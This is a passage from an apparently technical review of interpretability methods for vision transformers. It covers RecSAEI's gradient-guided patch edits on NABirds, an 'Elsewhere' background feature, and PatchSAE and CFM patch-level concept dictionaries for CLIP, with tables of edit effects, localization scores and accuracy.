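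$$\sum_p g_p\cdot v_p=\sum_p\sum_{k\in S_K}q_{p,k}^2$$

which can't be negative. A small enough positive edit will therefore always raise the feature inside the network, or at worst leave it unchanged. What the test adds is whether the effect survives larger edits and the trip through an image.

The test used 128 class-token features from NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, with five images per feature. For comparison, Gu and colleagues also moved the same patches directly along the raw gradient, by the same total amount. These are the changes in the class-token feature:

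| Strength | Edit | Change inside the network | Change after the trip through an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Raw gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.03 | Raw gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 |

The raw gradient has a much larger effect inside the network because it is the direction of fastest increase. But at a strength of 0.03 the image becomes incoherent, and the feature's activation ends up lower than it started. Directions from the patch dictionary combine things that real patches contain, which is probably why the decoder can render them.

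The edits also need to leave other features alone. Gu and colleagues measure this with selectivity, which is the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the other class-token features. RecSAEI was more selective than the raw gradient once they combined more than 32 patch features, and this held when they chose strengths that changed the target by roughly the same amount.

In a summary of the results that doesn't restate the number of features tested, 87.0% of edits moved the class-token feature in the intended direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The average rank correlation between edit strength and response was 0.93. The response rose at every step in only 73.9% of cases, so control is good but not exact. Edits to single patch features did worse, with 64.4% in the intended direction and a correlation of 0.71. One likely reason is that these edits follow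 a feature's direction without checking the gradient.

A further test supports the choice of patch features. Changing the highest-ranked patch features moved the class-token feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. The highest-ranked features received larger edits, but their effect was still about ten times as large relative to the size of the edit.

These results show that information in the patches picked out by the gradient can change the class-token feature. They don't measure localization, since Gu and colleagues don't report how often those patches lie on the relevant part of the bird.

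The edited images do help with another weakness of heatmaps. Two features can be active on the same patches but stand for different things, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Gu and colleagues gave a GPT-5.6 model some evidence about a patch feature and asked which of two similar photographs would activate it more. With heatmaps of strong examples and some images that barely activate the feature, the model was right 73.0% of the time for DINOv3 on NABirds. Adding edited images raised this to 74.8%. Across two encoders and four datasets, accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations, though never by more than 2 points. Gu and colleagues had already removed features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so the test provides little evidence about "Elsewhere" concepts.

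### An "Elsewhere" feature among the birds

"Elsewhere" concepts appear when RecSAEI breaks class-token features down into patch features. Gu and colleagues show three such breakdowns for NABirds, and patch feature 14716 ranks first in all of them. In the one with detailed figures, it scores 79.14 and the next feature scores 24.86. The heatmap for feature 14716 is bright around the bird and dark on it, and changing the feature everywhere alters almost the entire picture. Gu and colleagues identify it as an "Elsewhere" concept and conclude that such concepts are essential for representing that an object is present.

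That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The patch dictionary was trained on NABirds, where every photograph contains a bird, so a feature for "background" and one for "background, with a bird somewhere else" would be active on the same patches throughout the dataset. Only removing the bird could distinguish them, and Gu and colleagues don't report a masking map for this feature.

The ranking also doesn't show what role the feature plays, because the score $\sigma_k$ uses absolute values. A feature ranks high whether raising it strengthens or weakens the class-token feature. If the sensitivity is mostly negative, a patch on the bird could indicate that it is not background, which is quite different from background patches indicating a bird. Because the same patch feature ranks first for three different class-token features, it also can't be what distinguishes them.

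Gu and colleagues note that the feature is weaker on the bird than around it, but not absent. The bird looks dark partly because the heatmaps rescale the activations. In the breakdown with detailed figures, the feature's average activation on the chosen patches was 339.67, the highest of any feature listed. We would expect the feature to stay active on the bird if sparsity helps to create the hole, because Gu and colleagues allow about 32 active features per patch, four times as many as in the DINOv2 dictionary. A weaker feature is then less likely to drop out on the object. The encoders and training images also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

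### Learning CLIP concepts on patches

For CLIP, two projects avoid the step from pooled concepts to patches by learning the concepts on patches in the first place. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, introduced PatchSAE. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on ImageNet, using all the tokens from layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, including the class token. A feature's activation on each patch directly gives a heatmap. For a score for the whole image, they count the patches on which the feature is active:

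$$a_k=\sum_j \mathbf 1\,[\,z_{j,k}>\tau\,]$$

where $\tau$ is a small threshold. The image score therefore splits exactly over the patches, as with class activation maps. A large object counts for more than a small one, even if the feature is equally strong on both.

The main paper's evidence for localization consists of examples. One feature highlights the hen in two pictures of different styles, while other features highlight something yellow or a net. Another responds to the printed word "MILK". These maps look convincing, but examples can't show how often the features highlight the right region.

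*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements. Its model, the "Concept Foundation Model", learns 8,192 concepts from about 12 million web images. It uses patch vectors that CLIP-DINOiser has smoothed with DINO-like similarities, rather than CLIP's ordinary patch tokens. These vectors are still close to CLIP's text space, so the model can name its concepts automatically.

The autoencoder in CFM also sorts concepts from coarse to fine. It divides its features into six groups and requires the first group to rebuild the patch vectors by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on. If $z_{1:l_j}$ contains only the features up to the end of group $j$, the training loss is

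$$\mathcal L=\sum_j\big\lVert \hat x(z_{1:l_j})-x\big\rVert^2$$

The early features have to be useful without the later ones, so they tend to represent general concepts such as cars, while the later ones add detail.

For their locality score, Wittenmayer and colleagues take each labelled region in an image, find the concept whose active patches overlap it best, and average these overlaps. The score was 44.3 on PartImageNet, which labels parts of objects, and 44.5 on COCO-Stuff. They report that these scores are clearly better than PatchSAE's.

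The score allows a different concept to be the best match in each image, so a wing might match one concept in one photograph and an unrelated concept in the next, and both would count. The consistency score is stricter because it fixes one concept per label and averages its overlap over all images that contain both. CFM's consistency score was only 15.3 on PartImageNet and 13.1 on COCO-Stuff. This score is more relevant for a user who wants a dependable heatmap of "wing".

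Wittenmayer and colleagues showed annotators the five images where each of about 900 concepts was strongest, with the active regions highlighted. The annotators rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent. This doesn't contradict the low consistency score, which also includes images where the concepts are weaker.

The smoothing probably accounts for most of the localization. When Wittenmayer and colleagues left it out, segmentation and consistency both dropped sharply. In open-vocabulary segmentation, CFM averaged 41.3 mIoU over eight tests, compared with 41.4 for CLIP-DINOiser and 27.1 for MaskCLIP, so the autoencoder keeps the quality of its input but doesn't improve it.

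Patch concepts are also better for finding relations between concepts. CFM treats concept A as the parent of concept B if A is active on at least 75% of the patches where B is active, with stronger activations counting for more. "Car" can therefore be the parent of "wheel". With image-level concepts, "field" could become the parent of "cow" just because they often appear in the same photograph.

### The cost of giving up the pooled concept

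The loss in accuracy is small. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CFM's concepts, using each concept's maximum and average over the patches. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe on CLIP and with DN-CBM, whose concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on pooled CLIP embeddings.

| Input to the classifier | Can locate its concepts | ImageNet accuracy | Places365 accuracy |
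|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's pooled embedding | – | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Pooled concepts (DN-CBM) | No | 79.5 | 55.1 |
| Patch concepts (CFM) | Yes | 78.9 | 55.4 |

CFM's patch concepts also describe images better than DN-CBM's concepts do. GPT-5-mini checked whether each image contained its ten strongest concepts. CFM's concepts were present 42.8 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones, compared with 20.4 points for DN-CBM's. The two methods name their concepts differently, so the gap isn't due only to the choice of patches.

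More seriously, the concepts no longer explain CLIP's own pooled output. A CFM concept can be strong on a patch that does not contribute to CLIP's class token. CFM's classifier is a new model that combines patches in its own way, so its explanations apply to that classifier and not to CLIP's original predictions.

PatchSAE connects its features more closely to CLIP's prediction, because Lim and colleagues can put the autoencoder's output back into layer 11 and run the rest of the model. With all features in place, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the autoencoder's output lacked some useful information. Removing the features most active for a class lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. But the autoencoder also reconstructs the class token at that layer, so removing a feature can change the class token directly. The experiment therefore shows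 that the features affect CLIP's prediction, but it doesn't show that they do so through the patches the heatmap highlights.

CFM may also miss concepts that have no location in the image. Its dictionary contains nothing from the class token, and CLIP's pooled embedding may hold information about a scene that no single patch expresses well. PatchSAE has features for visual style, so patches can carry some of this information. But in DINOv2, a dictionary restricted to patches would miss the hundreds of features that fire only on register tokens and represent properties such as lighting and blur.
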